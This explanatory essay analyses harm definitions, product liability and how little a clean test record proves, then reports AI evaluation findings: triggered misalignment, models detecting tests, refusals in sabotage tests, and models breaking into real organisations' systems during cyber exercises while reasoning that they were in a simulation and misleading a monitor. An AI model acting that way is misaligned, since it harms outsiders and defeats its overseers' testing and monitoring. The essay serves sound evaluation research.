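An objective is factual if we can score it from the action, the circumstances and what actually happened. Examples include survival, survival minus a penalty for risk, and a rating from a doctor who reviews each case. The agent picks the action with the highest average score. An objective that includes harm isn't factual, because harm depends on what would have happened under the default action.

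"Counterfactual Harm" defines an action as strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. In the paper's example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 also saves 80% of patients and harms nobody. A policy is strictly harmful if it has any chance of choosing such an action. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if an agent could maximise it there by following such a policy. So an objective that leaves the agent indifferent between the two treatments is strictly harmful, because the agent might choose treatment 2.

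By Theorem 2, the objective of maximising utility minus λ times harm, with λ above zero, is never strictly harmful in any environment. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm than the chosen one, it would have a higher score, so the agent wouldn't have made that choice.

**Theorem 3** is about an agent that simply maximises the person's utility. If there is at least one action for which neither it nor the default is sure to turn out better than the other, then some change in outcomes makes the agent's objective strictly harmful. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would break this condition, but few others would.

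Suppose half of patients survive untreated, half survive on a drug, and surviving on the drug is independent of whether someone would have survived without it. Then a quarter of all patients die on the drug but would have lived untreated, and another quarter live only because of it. An agent that counts only survivors is indifferent between giving the drug and withholding it, so it may give the drug, even though withholding it leaves as many survivors and causes no harm.

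**Theorem 4** extends this to factual objectives in general, assuming at least two actions besides the default. For example, penalizing deaths on a dangerous drug more heavily than other deaths can avoid the problem in one environment, but the theorem implies that some change to that environment will make this fail.

To see why, suppose that half of patients survive on no treatment, half on drug 1 and half on drug 2. Survival on drug 2 is unrelated to survival without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.25. The results for drug 1 fit more than one story:

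- In a mild world, the people who survive on drug 1 are mostly people who would have lived anyway. Only 10% of patients die on it who would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1.
- In a harsh world, drug 1 mostly kills people who would have lived and saves people who would have died. Its harm is 0.4.

Half of the patients on drug 1 die in either world, so a factual objective gives drug 1 the same score in both. If the agent prefers drug 1, it makes a strictly harmful choice in the harsh world, and if it prefers drug 2, it makes one in the mild world. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help, because its new data would look the same in both worlds.

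Richens and colleagues state Theorem 4 for any factual objective, but their proof excludes the option of taking the default. An objective that rewards only the default would never be strictly harmful while the default is available, because the default is harmless by definition. This exception has little practical use because an agent with that objective would never give anyone a better treatment.

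### How much the theorems prove

The theorems prove that a bad change exists but don't estimate how likely it is. Richens and colleagues construct the changes by hand, and the proofs rely on different actions having exactly the same expected utility. If drug 1 saved 51% of patients and every other action saved 50%, choosing drug 1 in the harsh world would no longer be strictly harmful, because no other action would have as much utility. Many people would still object to a drug that killed about 40% of patients who would have lived, for a gain of one percentage point in survival, but the theorem as it stands wouldn't apply.

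Death rates alone don't determine how many patients a drug harmed, as we saw when we compared D with no treatment. This problem is more robust because it doesn't depend on a tie. It also affects the agent in Theorem 2, which can avoid strictly harmful actions only if it knows which world it is in. When nobody has the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using their upper bound on harm. For life and death, that bound is the smaller of the share who would survive untreated and the share who die on the treatment.

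Assuming the greatest possible harm is cautious, but it can lead to more deaths. Suppose 50% of patients survive untreated and 60% survive on a drug. The drug's harm could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. An agent that assumes 0.4 will withhold the drug if λ is above 0.25, because 0.6 − 0.4λ is then less than 0.5. If the true harm is zero, withholding the drug lets ten more patients in every 100 die without preventing any harm. The authors say that harm-averse agents can also go wrong through bad models or unsafe exploration.

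In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's health. Clinicians check its decisions and penalise harmful ones, it seems safe, and its makers deploy it widely. Theorem 4 implies that there is an environment in which the assistant would choose needlessly harmful treatments. The theorem doesn't show whether that environment involves a common change, such as older patients, or a bizarre coincidence in who reacts to which treatment, and anyone deciding whether to deploy the assistant needs to know this too.

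### If every environment counts

If the range includes every possible environment, the possible-harm definition classifies nearly every procedure as bad. When a procedure sometimes departs from the baseline without information about who will react badly, we can always imagine patients for whom the departure is fatal and the baseline is safe. Even a rule of testing every patient before treatment counts as bad, because the test could kill someone.

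The agent in Theorem 2 also fails. The theorem guarantees that it does no needless harm, but it will accept some harm for enough benefit, and under the definition a procedure is bad if it harms even one person. To avoid this, a procedure must follow the baseline or refuse every action that could hurt anybody.

One repair is to borrow the idea of strict harm and call a procedure bad only if, somewhere in the range, it does more harm than an available alternative that is at least as good overall. Surgery then isn't bad just because a few patients die from it. D is still bad if the range includes deficient patients, since the standard drug would save more of them and harm fewer.

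The repair helps with harms that are worth accepting, but the range of situations still matters because Theorem 4 is about strict harm. A defender of the possible-harm definition therefore needs a reason to include the deficiency but exclude an imaginary germ that turns the standard drug into poison. The obvious reason, that people with the deficiency exist and the germ doesn't, is a judgment about probability, which the definition was supposed to do without.

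### Procedures that choose their situations

The formula treats the distribution as fixed, but a procedure can change who gets treated. Suppose a hospital gives D but first asks about family history and turns away 80% of deficient patients. On average, one in every 1,000 arrivals is deficient, so the hospital treats 0.2 deficient patients per 1,000 arrivals. Its record looks five times better because deaths on D fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per 1,000 arrivals.

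The hospital's procedure is better if the people it turns away get the standard drug next door. If they go home untreated, 60% of them die, which adds 0.48 deaths per 1,000 arrivals. That brings the total to 0.58, worse than the 0.5 from giving everyone D. The hospital's statistics leave out these deaths because they cover only the patients it treats. Hanna's Jimmy, who avoided driving past the restaurant, could similarly claim that he never gave in there, but his avoidance harmed nobody.

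The remedy in this example is to start counting before the procedure has any influence, with everyone who comes for help. This is harder when the procedure changes people's health or habits, as antibiotics for every sore throat do by breeding resistant bacteria. We then have to give each procedure its own distribution and compare the totals:

Σ pπ(s) × L(π, s) − Σ pb(s) × L(b, s)

L is the loss in each situation (deaths, for example), pπ is the distribution the procedure brings about, and pb is the one the baseline would bring about. The result is a net figure, so gains for some people can cancel losses for others. Counting only losses requires comparing how each person fares under the procedure with how the same person would fare under the baseline, which may be impossible if different people fall ill.

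Richens and colleagues mention a related problem with systems that learn from users' ratings. Such a system can raise its ratings by giving people what they like or by changing what they like. Other researchers have proposed objectives that exclude any gain from changed preferences, so that the system has no incentive to manipulate people. That makes sense for training, but an assessment of the system's harm should include changes in preferences, because people may be worse off for having been manipulated.

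### Opponents who search for the harmful case

Frequencies are also a poor guide when somebody is looking for the dangerous situation. The pharmacist who works five days a week cuts the average harm of D by five-sevenths, because patients are equally likely to come on any day. But she doesn't protect a deficient woman whose nephew wants her dead and knows the rota, because he will bring his aunt in on a day when the pharmacist is off.

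The difference is clearer in software. Suppose a bank's login program has a fault that makes it accept one wrong code out of a billion. A customer who mistypes has a one in a billion chance of getting into someone else's account. A thief who can try 1,000 codes a second will find the fault within 12 days. If one login in 10,000 then comes from a thief who knows the code, the rate of wrongful entry is about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the rate from honest mistakes.

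An opponent also reacts to repairs. If the bank removes the faulty code, the thief looks for another weakness, whereas protecting patients with the deficiency doesn't make patients with other conditions more common. Each remaining weakness therefore gains weight after a repair, and engineers who fix the most likely attack but assume the others are no more likely than before will overestimate what they have achieved.

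The possible-harm definition is more useful against a capable opponent than it is in the hospital. The worst outcome such an opponent can bring about is close to what will actually happen, so the average case is close to the worst case. The range should then cover whatever opponents could plausibly find and have the resources to exploit. It can't include everything an opponent might do, because someone with complete control of a hospital could kill a patient under any prescribing rule.

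### What product law decides

Courts have to decide whether a ladder or a drill has a defective design, even though philosophers haven't agreed on a baseline and a distribution. The possibility of injury isn't enough to make a design defective, because people can hurt themselves on any ladder.

Many courts in the United States look to the American Law Institute's summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under its test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The baseline is the alternative design, and the range is the foreseeable risks. If we treat D as an ordinary product, the standard drug is the alternative, and D is defective if its makers could have foreseen what it does to deficient patients.

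Henderson and Twerski helped write the requirement and defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that most courts already applied it and that consumers' expectations alone can't work as a test. Critics dispute both the history and the policy. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared* calls the section "a wish list from manufacturing America" and argues that it makes the law more restrictive than ordinary negligence.

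If the baseline is a better design that the injured person has to identify, a very dangerous product with no reasonable alternative will usually pass. That seems right for D in a world without the standard drug, since D saves most patients who would otherwise die. It seems less right for a dangerous toy, which nobody needs. The requirement applies to most design claims but not all, so the law has some room for cases like the toy.

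The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) uses a level of safety as its baseline. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect, so a claimant couldn't win just by pointing to the standard drug. Prescribing software that applied a hospital's written rule would count as a product, though the written rule itself doesn't.

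The directive requires courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use" along with other circumstances, including the needs of the people the product is for. The 2022 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces, had said "use and misuse". The final article drops "misuse", but under the introductory recitals, in the text from the Council of the European Union, foreseeable use still includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration at a machine or the way children behave. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning about the deficiency wouldn't necessarily make D safe enough.

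The directive's recitals limit foreseeable use to what could result from lawful and predictable behaviour. This seems to leave out thieves and hackers, but the directive deals with them separately. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer of software that can learn remains liable if the software develops unexpected behaviour that causes harm.

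Another recital allows a court to find a product defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. On that approach, the two hospitals with the same rule would get the same verdict. Actual harm isn't the test for a defect, but only someone who has suffered damage can claim compensation.

Neither test assigns weights to the cases that count. The word "foreseeable" determines which cases those are, but judges and juries decide how much a rare death matters compared with a common bruise. This makes the answers less predictable than a formula would, but a formula would need figures that the parties seldom have.

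The European rules are also new. Under a correction made in May 2026, they cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Member states have until 9 December to pass implementing laws. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026, while ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, though its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

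The directive generally exempts the manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't enough to reveal the defect, either when D went on sale or during any later period when the manufacturer still controlled it. Countries may keep or introduce stricter rules under certain conditions. The exemption covers liability for damage from a defective product, so D would still count as defective even if its manufacturer owed nothing.

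## What a harmless record shows

Even if the hospital's rule of giving D is bad from the start, somebody still has to find that out. Until the first death, the doctors' only evidence may be a list of patients who recovered.

### No deaths in 500 patients

Suppose a hospital has given D to 500 patients and none of them has died. If each patient had an independent risk r of dying, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the record excludes any value of r that makes this chance less than 5%:

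(1 − r)⁵⁰⁰ < 0.05 when r > 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

So 500 recoveries exclude only death rates above about 0.6%, which is twelve times D's true rate of 0.05%.

Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives nearly the same answer. By that rule, it takes about 6,000 patients without a death to exclude a death rate of 0.05%. If D kills one patient in 2,000, three in 6,000 will die on average, and only about 5% of hospitals that treat 6,000 patients will see no deaths.

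A 95% confidence limit doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below it. To get a probability, the doctors have to start with how dangerous D seemed beforehand. Suppose they thought it equally likely that D kills one patient in 2,000 and that it kills nobody. If D kills one in 2,000, all 500 patients would recover 78% of the time, so their recovery lowers the probability that D is dangerous only from 50% to 44%.

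Even this example makes the danger unusually easy to detect, because nobody dies on the standard drug, so a single death would point to D. If 2% of patients died on the standard drug and 2.05% on D, a trial would need more than a million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

### When the patients change

The limit applies only to patients like those in the record. Suppose the island hospital has treated 6,000 patients without a death. Its doctors can correctly rule out a death rate above 0.05% for islanders, because the true rate there is zero. If they then open a clinic in a region where one person in 20 has the enzyme deficiency, D will kill one patient in 40 there, which is 50 times the limit.

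Treating more islanders wouldn't have revealed the danger, because a clean record is evidence only of a low average risk among the patients treated. That average may be low because D is safe for deficient patients or because hardly any of them have been treated. The new clinic will do well in the first case and badly in the second.

The calculation can also go wrong if the patients aren't independent. If the deficiency runs in families and the 500 patients come from 50 large families, the doctors learn less from the record than they would from 500 unrelated patients.

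### Testing the dangerous case on purpose

Doctors who suspected the deficiency could test for it directly. Suppose they had an accurate computer simulation of what D does to the body and ran it for five deficient patients. Each simulated patient would have a 50% chance of dying, so the chance of seeing at least one death is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. In ordinary practice, the hospital would treat about 5,000 real patients before it had five deficient ones.

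Five simulated survivals would also be informative, though they would rule out only a risk of death above 45% for deficient patients. Since one patient in 1,000 is deficient, that limits deaths from the deficiency to about 0.00045 per patient. The hospital would need about 6,600 ordinary patients without a death to reach the same limit. The simulations cover only the deficiency, but the ordinary patients would also provide evidence about every other way D might kill people like them, including ways nobody has imagined.

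The simulation works only if somebody thought of the enzyme deficiency. A team that had never heard of the enzyme would leave it out of the model, and every simulated patient would survive, however many the team ran. Even a good simulation can't show how many deficient patients will come, so the doctors still need a forecast of that number to weight the result.

It also helps to check that a dangerous system would fail the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI company Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of that attack and ran eight of its own Claude models in it. None of them attacked, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Without that result, the eight clean results might have meant only that the simulated attack was too hard to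 carry out.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

An AI company can run far more tests than a hospital has patients, but its users may send billions of requests. If a system gives no harmful answers in 10,000 tests, the company can rule out a harmful-answer rate above about 0.03%. At that rate, a billion similar requests would still produce about 300,000 harmful answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test. A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. For broader kinds of behaviour, they can estimate the chance by asking the same question many times. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They then measure how the highest elicitation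 probability grows as they test more queries, and extend the trend.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one in a thousand (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has halved while the number of queries has grown a hundredfold. If it halves again with the next hundredfold increase, the most dangerous of a million queries will have a chance of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%. A tester who asked each of the first 10,000 queries once would probably have seen no harmful answer. These figures are invented, but Jones and colleagues fitted a trend of this form and found that it could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

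The forecast still depends on users' queries resembling the test queries. It can estimate how bad the worst of a million similar queries will be, but a new kind of query may not follow the trend. Similarly, the hospital could measure small differences in how islanders react to D and extend the trend to a larger island, but those measurements would not predict what happens to someone without the enzyme.

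### Behaviour that needs a trigger

Researchers have deliberately built AI systems with this problem. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. For instance, it praised the idea of AI enslaving humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave bad answers like this about 20% of the time.

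The team then trained a version on examples in which the code was insecure only if the request contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time. With the phrase, it gave them at least as often as the first model. Someone who asked 500 questions without the phrase would have had more than a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and even a million such questions wouldn't have shown how the phrase changes the answers.

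*Conditional misalignment* (Betley, Owain Evans and others, 2026) reports that common ways of training away bad behaviour can leave it in place but limit it to contexts that contain certain triggers. So a clean score after such training may be weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score from a system that never failed. If the developer uses similar questions to find the problem, train the system and check the result, the system may have learned to behave well only on questions of that kind.

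### Systems that recognise tests

The trigger can also be the absence of a test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They would have passed the laboratory tests no matter how many a regulator ran.

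A language model can do this without being programmed to, because it may detect signs of a test in its input. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. Across 26 sets of tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%.

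After the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became less common if the model treated the situation as a test and more common if it didn't. So some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%, though the study doesn't show by how much.

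A test with no failures can provide less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the research. A refusal may be a problem in its own right, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the work had it agreed to do it. If half of 500 runs ended in refusals, only 250 would count towards the clean record, and the upper limit on the sabotage rate would double from 0.6% to 1.2%.

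Developers sometimes acknowledge this. OpenAI writes in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read alongside its findings on models that recognise tests.

### Harm inside and outside a simulation

Two sets of tests from 2026 resemble the pairs of hospitals. In September, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The tests ran in a simulated network, and no attack touched a live system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

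In the other set, the targets were real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes exercises in which Claude models had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Further searches found a fourth incident, from January.

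Outsiders were harmed in only one set of tests because the other had a working barrier around it. Under the realised-harm definition, these tests suggest that the Claude models' procedures are bad and GPT-6 Astra's isn't. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the systems were equally dangerous.

A closer pair of cases involves a single model, Claude Mythos 5. In Anthropic's tests, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In AISI's tests in July, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a maintainer refused it. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and says AISI found no resulting harm. It calls the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases because the outcome depended on people's vigilance. A less careful maintainer might have accepted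 the code from the same model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in Anthropic's own tests the access was a mistake. This difference matters for judging the testers, but it didn't make the model's conduct any safer. A set-up error can also be harmless to outsiders. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a misconfiguration in another AISI test put two models further inside a simulated network than the researchers had intended. The models had no internet access, so nobody learned what they would have done with it.

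The record of 141,006 runs is also a poor guide to what the models would do in the dangerous situation. Six of those runs is about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated an exercise that couldn't be solved within its stated scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the program running the simulation actively pushed the models towards bad behaviour. The gap still resembles the one between D's average risk for all patients and its risk for deficient patients. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that combined mixed signs of reality with no solution inside its scope, so its earlier tests hadn't revealed such severe behaviour.

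### Would the models have attacked real targets?

AISI says the main limitation of its September results is models' awareness of the simulation. A model that attacks a target it recognises as fake might leave a real one alone. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake in its reasoning in every run with severe harm.

This would be more reassuring if the models could tell simulations from real networks. During the real incident, Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation. An unnamed research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real. When Anthropic reran that part of the incident, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of the reruns that it was in a simulation. A model that attacks in 30% of the cases it takes for simulations, and never attacks a target it recognises as real, would still attack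 about 22% of real networks if it mistook 75% of them for simulations.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values or judgment, because the instructions had misled the models about the internet. It later changed its mind. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly made this judgment. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, and that it had been reckless.

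The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and gave it stronger evidence that the network was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. When they added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, it dropped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the attack, but whether Mythos 5 attacked did depend on what it was told.

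Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model kept interacting with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. If the testers had tried only one kind of warning on both models, they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of them.

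### A lucky stop

In its July account, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had recognised it was attacking a real company and stopped without anyone intervening. Anthropic later reran the model from that moment, for up to ten actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so stopping was not its typical behaviour in that situation.

A low chance of stopping at any one moment may still add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. But if something earlier in the run largely determined whether it would stop, then in most runs it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth and can't tell from the single original run.

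### Copies and people

We can offer a program the same bribe 1,000 times from the same starting point, or change only the amount and see whether it answers differently. This lets us separate what it tends to do from what it happened to do once. We can't run these tests on a person. If we want to know whether Judge Counterfactual would take a bribe, we can arrange for someone to offer him one, but he may suspect a trap, and he will remember the offer afterwards. We can't return him to the same morning to repeat the offer or vary the amount.

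But the copies have to face a realistic situation. Anthropic notes that its edits and simulated responses don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and that a model restarted halfway through an attack may carry on partly because the attack is already under way. Results also vary between situations. Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every rerun of the Mythos 5 incident, which would have been a perfect record if Anthropic had tested nothing else. But when Anthropic placed it in the research model's position, it declined in almost none of the reruns.

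We may not need samples if the program is simple. If the hospital's prescribing program allows 120 ages, 300 weights and 1,000 diagnoses, it has 36 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all and list every combination that leads to D. But a language model that accepts 100-word requests drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, so nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them.

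We can also look inside a language model, though its code is nothing like a written rule. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning at 234 of its actions explicitly mentioned that the environment was simulated, but at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. This might mean the reasoning didn't match the model's internal activity. But the tool can make things up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

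Reading a model's reasoning can make a dangerous action harder to spot. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's repeated claims in its reasoning that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too.

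Long experience with people gives us some idea of how their conduct in one situation relates to their conduct in another, so a few years of honest bookkeeping can be good evidence about someone even if nobody has ever offered them a bribe. We have far less experience with AI systems. Few people would have guessed, for example, that training a model to write insecure code would lead it to praise the enslavement of humans. A clean record of the same length may therefore be weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person.

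If a prescribing program makes a fatal mistake, every hospital that runs the same version has evidence about its own copy, including hospitals where nobody has died. A doctor's fatal mistake, by contrast, is little evidence about doctors at other hospitals.
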